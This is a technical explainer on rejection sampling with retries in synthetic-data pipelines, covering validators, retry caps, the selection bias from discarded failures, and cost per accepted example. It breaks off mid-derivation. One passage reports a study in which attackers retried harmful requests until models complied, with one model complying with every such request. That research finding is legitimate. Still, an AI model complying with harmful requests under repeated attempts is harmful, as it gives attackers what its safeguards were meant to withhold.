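# Rejection sampling with retries in synthetic data pipelines: yield, cost and the bias from discarding failures

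## How a generate, validate and retry loop works

Synthetic data is training or test material that a model writes in place of people. Rejection sampling with retries is a common way to produce it. A program prompts a language model for an example, checks the result, and retries if the check fails, up to a fixed number of attempts. The examples that pass form a dataset for training the same model or another one. The method needs little more than a prompt and an automatic check, so people use it for data as varied as arithmetic problems and patient records in a fixed format. But some requests fail much more often than others, so discarding failures produces a different mix of examples from the one intended.

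### The loop

In pseudocode:

```
for each item drawn from the intended distribution:
    accepted = none
    for attempt = 1 to K:
        candidate = generator(prompt for item)
        ok, reason = validator(item, candidate)
        log(item, attempt, ok, reason)
        if ok:
            accepted = candidate
            stop retrying
    if accepted:
        add (item, accepted) to the dataset
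    else:
        log item as discarded
```

An item is one thing the pipeline has to produce an example for, such as a question to answer. The generator is the model that writes candidates, and a candidate is one of its outputs before any check. The validator is whatever accepts or rejects a candidate. The retry cap, K, is the maximum number of attempts per item, including the first.

Suppose the item asks how many minutes a train trip takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:05. The answer in the key is 135, and the prompt requires a worked solution with the answer alone on the last line. On the first attempt, the generator subtracts 1450 from 1705 and ends with 255. The validator compares the last line with the key and rejects the candidate. The second candidate has sound reasoning but ends with "2 hours 15 minutes", so a strict comparison rejects it too. The third ends with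 135 and passes, so the question and that solution enter the dataset. With a limit of two attempts (K = 2), the question would have been discarded even though the generator had already solved it once. The validator also doesn't check the working, so a muddled solution that happened to end with 135 would have passed.

This item counts as one success in the pipeline's yield, the share of items that end with an accepted example. It adds only one pass from three candidates to the candidate pass rate, the share of all candidates that pass. A pipeline that allows enough retries can have a high yield despite a low candidate pass rate.

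Each retry in the example is an independent draw from the same prompt. Retrying this way only helps if the generator samples with some randomness. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most likely next token, so the second attempt will mostly repeat the first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a typical temperature range. Feedback retries, which first tell the generator what was wrong, are not independent, and the mathematics below does not cover them.

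Each item has a pass probability p, the chance that a single attempt at it passes. This probability depends on the item, the prompt, the generator and the validator. For example, loosening the validator's comparison to accept "2 hours 15 minutes" as correct raises p for the train question without any change to the generator.

### Validators and the failures they catch

The validators that take the least compute check whether the output parses and has the required fields. Linters, which inspect code without running it, check a little more. NVIDIA's *Validators*, a documentation page for its synthetic-data tool NeMo Data Designer, describes one linter for Python and one for SQL, the database query language. Python code passes if the linter reports nothing worse than a warning, so a function that sorts a list in the wrong order can pass. Users can also write their own check (NVIDIA's example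 requires a price above zero) or send records to an outside service for validation.

Execution is a stronger test. For code this usually means unit tests, which run the program on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. In mathematics the strictest version is a proof assistant, which verifies every step of a formal proof, whereas the answer match in the train example checked only the last line. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses a proof assistant called Lean.

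Much data has no answer key and no code to run, so a second language model often serves as judge. *STAR-1* (2025), which built a small dataset for training reasoning models to respond safely, is a strict example. GPT-4o scored each sample on safety, use of the relevant policy and soundness of reasoning. *STAR-1* kept only the 2,368 samples that scored 10 on every criterion, then filtered these again to keep a balance across eight safety categories and 18 data sources.

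If a validator returns a score, someone has to choose the threshold for passing. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) formally separates scoring from verification. A reward model returns a number, a verifier returns 0 or 1, and the number matters only through the probability that a candidate with that score will pass the verifier. A pipeline with a judging model but no verifier has only the score, so its threshold determines which candidates pass without establishing that they are good.

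At least until recently, automatic checks were less common in practice than this description might suggest. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, conducted between May and August 2024. The most common way they validated synthetic data was to look through some of it by hand. One participant's team relied on the generating model's own confidence, treating anything above 90% as high quality, which the participant acknowledged was circular. The sample is small, all American, and more than two years old.

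A candidate can fail because its content is wrong, but it can also fail for reasons that have little to do with whether the generator could do the task. The content can be right but in the wrong format. The generator can refuse, the server can time out before anything arrives, or the output can hit a length limit and stop partway. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* page lists several of these as reasons a run returns fewer records than requested, and recommends a higher token limit when responses break off partway through a JSON object.

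The reason for a failure matters because retries help with some kinds more than others. A timeout often happens by chance, and the next attempt succeeds. An output cut off because the item needs a long answer will probably be cut off again, and a refusal triggered by the topic is likely to recur under the same prompt. If the log records only "failed", these cases can't be told apart.

Even a lenient filter can remove more responses from some models and prompts than from others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a judging model to filter responses collected for analysis rather than training. The judge was told to ignore quality and fail a response only for a clear fault, such as a refusal, an answer that stopped mid-sentence, or leaked system text. It removed 3.46% of the responses from one Google model, gemma-2-9b-it, and 0.93% from the newer gemma-3-12b-it.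 Removal rates also varied by prompt, so the study restricted each comparison to prompts where every model kept at least 30 valid responses. This makes the comparison fair but excludes the prompts with the most failures.

### Classical rejection sampling

The name comes from statistics, where the procedure comes with a guarantee. Someone wants draws from a target distribution but can only draw from a different one, the proposal. They find a constant M large enough that target(y) ≤ M × proposal(y) for every y. Then they draw y from the proposal, accept it with probability

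target(y) / (M × proposal(y)),

and otherwise throw it away and start again.

*A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) proves that the accepted draws follow the target exactly. The chance of drawing a particular y and then accepting it is proposal(y) × target(y) / (M × proposal(y)). The proposal cancels, which leaves target(y)/M. Summing this over all y gives the overall acceptance rate, 1/M. Dividing target(y)/M by 1/M gives target(y), the probability of y among accepted draws. The number of draws until the first acceptance follows a geometric distribution with mean M.

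The textbook's example uses a uniform proposal for the target 6x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1. The target peaks at 1.5 when x = 0.5, so M = 1.5. The procedure always accepts a draw at 0.5, accepts a draw at 0.1 with probability 0.36, and accepts two thirds of draws overall. The acceptance rate falls in higher dimensions, because with d independent coordinates the constant becomes M to the power d. With ten coordinates of this kind, the procedure needs about 58 draws per acceptance.

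A pass/fail check is a special case of rejection sampling in which accepting a candidate requires no random draw. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) describes a geometric version, which samples from a region D by drawing a point from a larger region and keeping it if it lies in D. For a language model, let v(y) be 1 if the validator passes candidate y and 0 if not. The target is the generator's own distribution restricted to passing candidates and rescaled, proposal(y) × v(y) / p, where p is the probability that a candidate passes. Then M = 1/p and the acceptance probability reduces to v(y), so the loop can run without p being known in advance.

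Kruszewski and colleagues use the same target for reasoning problems. They point out that it preserves the original model's relative probabilities among correct answers. Of all distributions that give probability only to correct answers, it is also the closest to the original model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

### What pipelines do instead

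Suppose the generator solves an item by algebra 20% of the time, by trial and error 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise, so p = 0.3. Two thirds of the accepted solutions use algebra and one third use trial and error, the same 2:1 ratio as before the check. The retry cap K does not change this ratio. The chance that attempt k is the first to pass and yields a particular correct y is (1 − p)^(k−1) × proposal(y), and summing over k = 1 to K multiplies proposal(y) by the same factor for every correct y. Within one item, the loop is therefore exact rejection sampling, provided the retries are independent and the validator's verdict on a given candidate never changes.

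A cap on retries changes the mix of items in the accepted data, because harder items are more likely to run out of attempts. Suppose 60% of the items are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, with pass probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.02 per attempt. With no cap, every item would eventually pass and the 60/30/10 mix would be preserved, but an easy item would take 1.25 attempts on average and a hard one 50. With a cap of K = 5 attempts, an easy item almost always passes, a medium item has an 83% chance, and a hard one has less than 10%. The resulting gap between the intended and the accepted distribution is selection bias, and it grows with the spread in pass probabilities.

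The loop needs a cap on retries. Rejection sampling is guaranteed to end only if M is finite, which here means that p, the probability that an attempt passes validation, is above zero. A question with a misprinted answer key may have p = 0, in which case an uncapped loop would retry it forever.

A loop with K = 1 is also exact rejection sampling on pairs of item and candidate. However, nobody chose the target distribution, which consists of the pairs that pass and so weights each item in proportion to its p.

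Many pipelines rank candidates instead of passing or failing them. In the usual version, as Lambert describes it, the pipeline generates 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt, scores them all with a reward model, and fine-tunes on the best. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four completions each. Taking the top completion for each prompt keeps all five prompts, while taking the top five completions overall keeps two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best score was only 0.6. Selecting per prompt loses no prompts, but it accepts a poor completion if a prompt has nothing better.

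In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Ul Haque and colleagues (2025) restate a known exact procedure for scores. It accepts a candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r is the candidate's reward, r_max is an upper bound on rewards, and α is the penalty for moving away from the original model. They note that α is often small in practice, which makes acceptance rare. With α = 0.1, a candidate whose reward is 0.5 below r_max is accepted 0.7% of the time. People therefore take the best of N instead, which always keeps a fixed share of candidates and in effect samples from a target with a reshaped reward.

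### Origins

Statisticians often credit John von Neumann with the first algorithmic use of rejection sampling, although *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* finds the idea earlier, in Buffon's needle, an eighteenth-century experiment. Language-model researchers borrowed the name fairly loosely. Lambert describes the analogy this way: high-quality completions are the target, the current model is the proposal, and a reward model filters the outputs. Lambert's early examples include OpenAI's WebGPT, which answered questions using web searches, and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Lambert also calls the method one of the least documented in its area, with no canonical implementation.

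Another line of work checked responses against answer keys. STaR (2022, unrelated to the STAR-1 dataset) had a model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers, fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. When the model failed, STaR gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for the reasoning again, which was an early way to keep items that the filter would otherwise discard. In 2023, work on school mathematics gave this recipe the name rejection sampling fine-tuning, which means training only on generated responses that passed a check. RAFT, from the same year, selected responses by reward instead. Llama 3 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 both used rejection sampling to build fine-tuning data, and DeepSeek-R1 used a partly trained reasoning model to generate the responses.

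Kruszewski and colleagues show that fine-tuning on a fixed set of base-model samples that passed the verifier minimises the forward KL divergence from the filtered target to the model. This divergence penalises the model for leaving out answers the target contains. The result applies to each question separately, however, and a question with no accepted sample contributes nothing to the training signal.

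### Retry limits and dropped records in one current tool

By default, NeMo Data Designer allows five full conversation restarts per generation call and zero correction rounds within a conversation (NVIDIA, *data_designer.config.run_config*). If the first conversation does not count as a restart, each call gets up to six independent attempts (K = 6), and the hard items from the example above would survive about 11% of the time.

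NVIDIA's *Architecture & Performance* guide suggests seven restarts and two correction steps for strict schemas, and three restarts for simple text. When most records finish quickly but a few take much longer, it recommends fewer restarts, simpler schemas and better prompts. This is sensible advice for speed, but the slow records are likely to include the ones that keep failing. Cutting restarts from five to three would lower the survival rate of a medium item from 88% to 76%, and of a hard item from 11% to 8%.

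*Async All the Way Down* (Manoel, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), an engineering note on the tool's scheduler, divides errors into two classes. The scheduler sets aside tasks that hit rate limits, timeouts or temporary server faults, retries them up to a set number of times, and then drops any that still fail. If output is malformed or fails validation, the scheduler drops the row immediately and cancels any later steps that depended on it. Presumably the restarts run out before the scheduler drops the row, since they take place inside the model call whose outcome the scheduler sees.

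For content checks, by contrast, a validation column adds a pass/fail flag to each record, and the only retries NVIDIA describes are for network and server errors on remote checks. So a Python function that fails the linter gets a flag but apparently no second attempt. A user who then filters on that flag is running the loop with K = 1 for code quality, whatever the restart setting. A pipeline can also combine such checks. NVIDIA's *Dev Notes* describe one for SQL data that uses both code validators and judge scoring, and report that its data raised a model's score on the BIRD benchmark from 26.77 to 41.80. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the filtering, since the pipeline also changed how it sampled and generated the data.

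By default, the whole run also stops early once more than half of its tasks end in errors, with monitoring from the tenth task on. A run made up entirely of hard items would probably reach this limit almost at once. The *Generation Configuration* page describes a similar limit for another NVIDIA generator, which stops after a set number of consecutive invalid batches, with a default threshold of 80% invalid records.

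A run that finishes can still produce fewer records than requested. NVIDIA tells users to check for this by counting the rows in the output. The tool also exports running totals of generated and dropped records, which give the yield. To find which items are missing, a user has to compare the output with the list of requested items.

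## How the retry cap changes the mix of accepted items

How much the missing items change the mix depends on how often the pipeline draws each kind of item and how likely that kind is to pass before its attempts run out.

### The distribution of accepted items

Let P(x) be the probability that the pipeline draws an item of kind x. Let φ_K(x), the acceptance within the cap, be the chance that such an item passes within K attempts. The pipeline draws an item of kind x and gets an accepted example from it with probability P(x) × φ_K(x). Summing this over all kinds of item gives Z, the expected yield. Dividing by Z gives the distribution of accepted items:

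Q_K(x) = P(x) × φ_K(x) / Z

Q_K equals P only if φ_K(x) is the same for every item that can occur. Failures therefore change the mix only when some items are more likely to fail than others. If every item had a 5% chance of acceptance, the dataset would be small but still have the intended proportions.

*CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) states this result as a proposition. Its pipeline draws the facts of a case, such as a patient's diagnoses and vital signs, from a causal model, then asks a language model to write a clinical note that contains them. The paper argues that the language model fails more often on rare or counter-intuitive combinations, so discarding failures removes those combinations from the data. Its φ_K allows the pass probability to change between attempts, so the formula also covers feedback retries. With independent attempts, φ_K = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

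Classical rejection sampling follows the same formula, which *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) derives for coin flips. The statistician chooses the acceptance probability so that its product with the proposal is proportional to the target. In a retry loop the items already come from the target, so the correct acceptance probability would be a constant. But nobody chooses the actual probability, which depends on what the generator can do and what the validator accepts, and varies from item to item.

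Many pipelines keep drawing new items until they have as many accepted examples as they want. This brings the dataset to its target size but doesn't correct the mix. In the running example, with 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard items, getting 10,000 accepted examples at K = 5 takes about 11,640 items. About 1,164 of these are hard, but only about 112 of those pass, compared with the 1,000 hard examples that a dataset with the intended mix would have.

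### The running example

The pass probabilities are 0.8 for easy items, 0.3 for medium and 0.02 for hard. The last column of the table gives the total variation distance from the intended mix, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the accepted and intended shares. It equals the fraction of examples that would have to change kind for the mix to be right.

| Cap K | Yield | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total variation |
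|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 57.2% | 83.9% | 15.7% | 0.35% | 0.239 |
| 5 | 85.9% | 69.8% | 29.1% | 1.1% | 0.098 |
| 20 | 93.3% | 64.3% | 32.1% | 3.6% | 0.064 |
| 100 | 98.7% | 60.8% | 30.4% | 8.8% | 0.012 |

With a single attempt per item, the accepted data has 240 easy items for every hard one, against an intended ratio of 6 to 1. The ratio is 40 times too high because easy items pass at a rate of 0.8 and hard items at 0.02. Allowing up to five attempts lowers it to 62 to 1, and allowing 100 lowers it to about 7 to 1. The hard share is still below its target at 100 attempts, and raising it to 9.9% takes 223.

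The yield is a poor guide to the mix of accepted items. At K = 20, the yield is 93%, but two thirds of the hard items are missing. Hard items are such a small share of the request that losing most of them barely lowers the yield.

The medium share passes its intended 30% at K = 6, peaks at about 32.3% around K = 14, and then falls. At the peak, nearly all medium items pass while most hard ones still fail, so easy and medium items make up the shortfall in hard ones. Checking only the medium share at K = 6 would suggest that the mix was fine, even though the hard share was 1.3%.

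For small p, φ_K is close to 1 − e^(−pK), so the cap acts as a soft cutoff at a pass probability of about 1/K. Items with pass probabilities of 0.1/K, 1/K and 3/K are accepted about 10%, 63% and 95% of the time, respectively. Raising K lowers the cutoff but requires more attempts.

### Bounding the shift from the discarded share

In most pipelines, the items' pass probabilities are unknown, but the number of discarded items is usually known and is enough to bound the shift in the mix of accepted items.

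The bound follows from a result in *Setoka* (2026), a benchmark built around synthetic phone users. *Setoka* draws five personality scores per user from a normal distribution and redraws all five if any falls outside the valid range. It proves that conditioning on acceptance changes a distribution by exactly the rejection probability, measured in total variation, because that much probability moves from the rejected region to the accepted one. The rejection probability for the personality scores is 0.42%, so the redraws barely change their distribution.

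In a retry loop, acceptance depends on chance as well as on the item, so the result applies to the joint distribution of items and the outcomes of their attempts. Discarding failures shifts that distribution by exactly the discarded share, 1 − Z. Looking only at the items can't increase the distance, so the mix of items shifts by at most 1 − Z. In the running example, this bound is 0.141 at K = 5, where the true distance is 0.098. At K = 20 the bound is much closer to the true distance, 0.067 against 0.064, because by then nearly every discarded item is hard.

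Some pipelines discard few items at the retry limit. *ToolLoop* (2026), which makes examples of models calling software tools, kept 11,024 examples and discarded 280 that still failed at the limit. Those 280 were 2.5% of the total, so discarding them moved the mix by at most 2.5 percentage points. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) allowed five rounds for each reference answer, and fewer than 3% of samples ran out of rounds. Its pipeline then writes deliberately flawed versions of those answers, a step the paper describes as harder, and failures there can shift the mix further.

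The bound is too loose to be useful for other pipelines. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo Data Designer* that NVIDIA's SQL pipeline generated 300,000 candidates and kept 96,500. With 68% rejected, the mix could have stayed almost the same, or a record type that made up two thirds of the requested data could have disappeared entirely. They acknowledge that discarding candidates can skew the mix of accepted data, and recommend comparing it with the intended mix after validation.

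A small bound also gives little protection to rare kinds of item. A category that made up 2% of *ToolLoop*'s requests could have disappeared entirely among the 2.5% discarded. *ToolLoop* takes the small number of discards as a sign that the limit mostly removes examples with unresolved errors, but that can't be concluded from the number alone. Averages can also shift more than the bound may suggest. *Setoka* shows that rejecting a share δ can shift the mean of a numerical attribute by up to √δ / (1 − δ) standard deviations, or 0.16 for δ = 2.5%.

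### Effects on attributes that nobody filtered on

The validator can change the distribution of an attribute it never checks. For any numerical attribute f, the average over accepted items minus the intended average equals the covariance of f with φ_K, divided by Z, so attributes that correlate with difficulty shift. Suppose correct answers average 100 words for easy items, 300 for medium and 1,000 for hard. The intended mix would average 250 words per answer, but the accepted data at K = 5 averages 168. A model would then be trained on answers that are on average a third shorter than intended, even though the pipeline has no rule about length.

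Selection can also create relationships between attributes. Suppose half of all patient profiles have a fever and half have a slow heart rate, independently of each other. Most profiles give the generator no trouble, but when a profile has both, the generator tends to write a faster heart rate instead, and only 20% of these profiles pass within the cap. Profiles with both then fall from 25% of the data to 6%. Among accepted patients, 17% of those with a fever have a slow heart rate, compared with 50% of those without. Even if every accepted note is accurate, the dataset contains a strong association that the designer deliberately left out.

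### Retries for a single item

This distortion does not arise among the valid outputs for a single item, because independent retries leave their relative odds unchanged. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) relies on this fact. It tests whether language models can produce random numbers, for instance by asking 100 times for a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean 18 and comparing the answers with true draws. If an output is malformed, the same prompt is resampled up to five times, and the paper states that these retries do not bias its metrics.

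The claim about the retries is correct, even though models needed them at very different rates. On real-world scenarios, Llama-3.2-1B-instruct needed a retry on 69% of calls and GPT-5.4 on none. Each task is scored from its own draws, so a task with many failures is not outnumbered by the others. However, the validity check does affect the scores, because it also rejects values that the distribution could never produce. A model that often gives impossible answers is therefore scored only on its remaining ones. This would happen with any cap, including K = 1.

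The result also requires the loop to keep the first success in order of attempts. If attempts run in parallel and the loop keeps whichever success finishes first, the mix can shift toward faster methods. In the previous section's example, the generator solves an item by algebra 20% of the time and by trial and error 10% of the time. Suppose five attempts start together and algebra always finishes sooner. A trial-and-error solution is then accepted only if no attempt succeeds by algebra, so the algebra share of accepted solutions rises from 67% to 81%.

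*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a bias of this kind in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on responses as they come back. Short sequences tend to finish first and dominate the early batches. DeepSeek's remedies include limiting how many requests run at once for each dataset and discarding some of the short early samples. A simpler remedy for a retry loop is to number the attempts before they start and keep the lowest-numbered one that passes.

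### Rules for keeping candidates

A pipeline that draws several candidates per item can follow rules other than stopping at the first success. The formula still holds for these rules if the expected number of examples kept from an item replaces φ_K(x). The table applies five rules to the running example, each with at most 20 draws per item, and gives shares of the accepted examples.

| Rule | Easy | Medium | Hard |
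|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first success | 64.3% | 32.1% | 3.6% |
| Keep every success among 20 draws | 83.9% | 15.7% | 0.35% |
| Make 20 draws, keep at most four successes | 66.8% | 32.1% | 1.1% |
| Draw until four successes or the cap, keep what passed | 66.8% | 32.1% | 1.1% |
| Same, but drop items with fewer than four | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.007% |

If the pipeline keeps every success among M draws, an item x contributes M × p(x) examples on average. M is the same for all items and cancels, so the mix is proportional to P(x) × p(x), as with a single attempt. Twenty draws give an average of 16 examples from each easy item and 0.4 from each hard one, and 2,000 draws would give the same proportions. Extra draws do improve coverage, since a third of the hard items appear at least once after twenty draws, compared with 2% after one.

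Keeping every correct response is nonetheless common. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) point out that this tilts the accepted data towards easier prompts in iterative rejection sampling fine-tuning, which usually generates the same number of responses for every prompt. Their method varies that number by prompt.

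Limiting how many accepted samples are kept per item removes most of the bias towards easy items. With a limit of one, the mix of items is the same as when the pipeline stops at the first success. Higher limits move the mix back towards the one from keeping every accepted sample, because easy items can reach the higher limit and hard items rarely can. The pipeline also has to select the samples it keeps either at random or in order of attempts, because a rule such as keeping the shortest would change the distribution of samples within each item.

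Stopping an item's draws once it has k successes yields the same number of examples as always drawing up to the cap and keeping at most k. Stopping early only saves draws, because any further successes would be discarded. Yao and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Tong and colleagues that samples until each prompt has a set number of correct answers. With no cap, a rule like this gives every solvable item the same number of examples and preserves the intended mix exactly, but a hard item with a 2% success rate would need 200 draws on average to reach four successes.

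The mix of accepted items depends heavily on what the pipeline does with items that fall short of four successes. If it drops them, hard items make up only about one example in 14,500, because an item with p = 0.02 has a 33% chance of at least one success in 20 draws but only a 0.06% chance of four.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) limited the cap's effect on the mix by repeating kept solutions. It sampled solutions to 579 mathematics problems, stopping at 8 kept solutions or 24 draws, and 577 problems reached 8. Repeated solutions filled the gap for the other two, taking up 6 of 4,480 training slots, so each problem kept its share of the data. This worked because the model could solve these problems fairly often. A problem needs a pass probability of at least a third to average 8 successes in 24 draws.

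*CoScale-RL* (2026) also kept the mix of problems fixed. It collected 10 correct solutions for each of 90 problems in combinatorics and probability, then trained separate models on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 or 10 solutions per problem. Every problem had equal weight in every run, so a change in the mix can't explain differences between the runs.

### Why more independent retries reduce the distortion

In the running example, the distance from the intended mix falls at every step in the table. This holds for any set of items, as long as the retries are independent.

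The weight of an item is w_K(x) = Q_K(x) / P(x) = φ_K(x) / Z. A weight of 1 means the item has its intended share, and the average weight under P is always 1. The χ² divergence of Q_K from P is the average of (w_K − 1)² under P. It equals the variance of φ_K divided by Z² (as Cheng and colleagues also show), which is the squared coefficient of variation of φ_K. In the running example, the divergence is 0.256 at K = 1, 0.095 at K = 5, 0.046 at K = 20 and 0.0016 at K = 100.

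Going from one attempt to two changes an item's chance from p to p(2 − p). That multiplies the chance of a hard item by 1.98, of a medium item by 1.7 and of an easy item by 1.2. In general,

φ_(K+1) = 1 − (1 − φ_K)^((K+1)/K).

This is an increasing, concave function of φ_K that equals zero when φ_K is zero. The ratio of any such function to its input falls as the input grows, so another attempt always multiplies small chances by a larger factor than large ones.

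Both sets of weights average 1, so there is a threshold value of φ_K below which the extra attempt never lowers a weight and above which it never raises one. The difference d = w_K − w_(K+1) therefore averages zero, is at most zero below the threshold and is at least zero above it, while the sum s = w_K + w_(K+1) increases with φ_K. The drop in χ² is the average of w_K² − w_(K+1)², which equals the average of d × s. Because d averages zero, subtracting the threshold value of s from s doesn't change this average. After the subtraction, d and the shifted s are both at most zero below the threshold and at least zero above it, so their product is never negative and χ² cannot rise. χ² stays the same only if all items that can pass have the same pass probability.

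Economists have a more general version of this argument for incomes. In *Modeling inequality and spread in multiple regression*, Aaberge, Bjerve and Doksum (2006) show that transforming incomes by a function of this shape makes them more equal, as measured by the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income held by the poorest part of the population. Their proof assumes continuous distributions. *Transform orders and stochastic monotonicity of statistical functionals* (2021) gives the corresponding implication for non-negative variables with a finite mean. If we treat φ_K as income, the weight w_K is income divided by its mean.

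The Lorenz ordering also determines how other distance measures change. According to a theorem in *A new κ-deformed parametric model for the size distribution of wealth* (2018), one distribution is at least as equal as another in the Lorenz sense exactly when the average of every convex function of the ratio of income to mean income is no higher for the first distribution than for the second. Total variation is half the average of |w − 1|, and the KL divergence of Q_K from P is the average of w × log w. Both functions are convex, so both distances shrink along with χ².

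The retry cap changes the mix of accepted items even when retries use no feedback. Cheng and colleagues claim, as part of a theorem about feedback retries, that χ² stays the same if the pass probability does not change between attempts. The running example is a counterexample, because its pass probabilities never change between attempts but χ² falls from 0.256 at K = 1 to 0.095 at K = 5.

The guarantee applies to the distribution over items, not to the distribution over coarser labels such as language. Suppose half the items are in French and half in German. Every French item has p = 0.5, while half the German items always pass and the other half never do. With one attempt, both languages have a 50% acceptance rate, so the accepted items split evenly between them. With up to five attempts, the acceptance rate rises to 97% for French but stays at 50% for German, and the German share of accepted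 items drops to 34%. The distribution over items is now closer to the intended one, with χ² down from 0.5 to 0.33, but a team that monitored only language would see a bias appear as it raised the cap.

### Slow convergence and items that never pass

The running example makes high caps look more effective than they often are, because none of its items has a pass probability below 0.02. Real collections often have a long tail of items with much smaller probabilities. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied 128 mathematics problems attempted by the Pythia models, and 159 harmful requests that attackers retried until a model complied. The chance of having no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts for each problem or request, but its average over the whole set usually fell more slowly, as a power law.

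An item's chance of failing all K attempts falls exponentially with K, but the share of all items without a success can still fall as a power law. If the density of pass probabilities p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), that share shrinks like K^(−b), a result also derived in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026). If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the discarded share is 1/(K + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many attempts. With b = 0.5, which means more items near zero, halving it takes four times as many. The bound on the shift in the mix of accepted items shrinks at the same slow rate. Llama 3 8B was one exception. It complied with every harmful request within the sampling budget, and the share of requests without a success fell faster than any power law.

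Items with p = 0 are never accepted, whatever the retry cap K. As K grows, the accepted mix approaches the intended distribution restricted to items that can pass. If 5% of items have p = 0, the total variation distance between the accepted mix and the intended distribution approaches 0.05.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the bias vanishes if every item's pass probability is above some positive minimum. They consider this assumption reasonable because sampling at a positive temperature gives every text some probability, though they concede that it can be astronomically small. The argument doesn't quite fit their own experiments, which use nucleus sampling. At each step, this method keeps only the most likely tokens, here those that make up 95% of the probability, and gives all others zero. Greedy decoding is more extreme because it keeps only the most likely token. An item that the generator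 would solve 40% of the time when sampling has a pass probability of zero if its greedy response is wrong. Yao and colleagues say that STaR suffers from severe bias across prompts of different difficulty because it uses greedy decoding.

Repeated failures cannot prove that p is zero. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) drew at least 16,384 samples per problem and continued until it had 10 successes or 32,768 samples. It notes that even with this many samples, a pass rate below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, will probably look like zero. The uncertainty is far greater with a typical retry cap. After five straight failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is still 45%, and a medium item from the running example fails five times in a row 17% of the time.

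## Yield and cost per accepted example

A higher retry cap brings the accepted data closer to the intended mix, but the extra attempts go mostly to items that are likely to fail again.

### Attempts per accepted example

With independent retries, the loop makes attempt k + 1 only if the first k attempts all failed, which has probability (1 − p)^k. Summing this over k = 0 to K − 1 gives the expected number of attempts on an item:

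(1 − (1 − p)^K) / p

The numerator is φ_K, the chance that the item is accepted within the cap. Dividing by φ_K gives 1/p attempts per accepted example, so the cap doesn't affect this number for items of one kind. Hard items in the running example (p = 0.02) take 50 attempts per accepted example on average at any cap. With K = 1, the pipeline tries about 50 hard items once each to get one success, and with a very high cap it tries one item about 50 times. Because attempts are independent, the next attempt has the same chance of success whether it goes to the same item or a fresh one of the same kind.

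Across different kinds of item the cap does matter, because a higher cap buys more of the expensive ones.

| Cap K | Yield | Attempts per item | Attempts per accepted example | Hard items' share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2% | 1.00 | 1.75 | 10% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 2.06 | 2.40 | 23% |
| 20 | 93.3% | 3.41 | 3.66 | 49% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 6.09 | 6.17 | 71% |

At K = 100, the hard 10% of items take 71% of all attempts. The averages in the table also understate how many attempts the last accepted examples take. Raising K from 1 to 5 takes 3.7 attempts per additional accepted example, raising it from 5 to 20 takes 18, and raising it from 20 to 100 takes 50, because by then almost all the items still failing are hard. A dataset of 10,000 examples in exactly the intended mix would take 67,500 attempts, compared with about 17,500 for 10,000 examples at K = 1.

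The cost per accepted example never falls as the cap rises, whatever the spread of pass probabilities. Items with a high p tend to leave the loop early, so the average p of the items still failing falls or stays the same each round. Each round therefore has a success rate no higher than the one before, and adding it can't lower the average cost. *More Bang for the Buck* proves this and concludes that the policy with the lowest cost per accepted example is to move on after every attempt. If new items are free and unlimited, a pipeline whose only goal is a large number of accepted examples should never retry, though K = 1 also gives the most distorted mix.

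A pipeline with a fixed list of items faces the same trade-off when choosing the order of its attempts. It can finish with one item before starting the next, or work in rounds, giving every unsolved item one attempt per round. Suppose it has 1,000 items from the running example and a budget of 1,428 attempts. Two full rounds use up the budget and yield about 733 accepted examples, of which 4 are hard. If the pipeline instead works item by item with K = 20, it uses up the budget after about 419 items and yields 391 accepted examples, of which 14 are hard. Rounds produce nearly twice as many examples but fewer than a third as many hard ones. If the budget is large enough to try every item until it is solved or reaches the cap, both orders use the same number of attempts and give the same mix.

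*More Bang for the Buck* tested rounds on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues for coding agents to fix. Rounds solved as many issues as the item-by-item method with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. The item-by-item method in this comparison never gives up on an issue, so a pipeline that already caps attempts per issue would save less.

### Diminishing returns when pass probabilities vary

Using three kinds of item simplifies the arithmetic, but real items have a range of pass probabilities p. The Beta distribution is a common model for that range, with density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). A small α puts many items near p = 0, and a small β puts many near p = 1.

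An item with pass probability p survives K failures with probability (1 − p)^K. Multiplying the density by this factor only changes the exponent of (1 − p), so the items still failing after K attempts follow a Beta distribution too, with parameters α and β + K. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so the next attempt succeeds with probability

α / (α + β + K)

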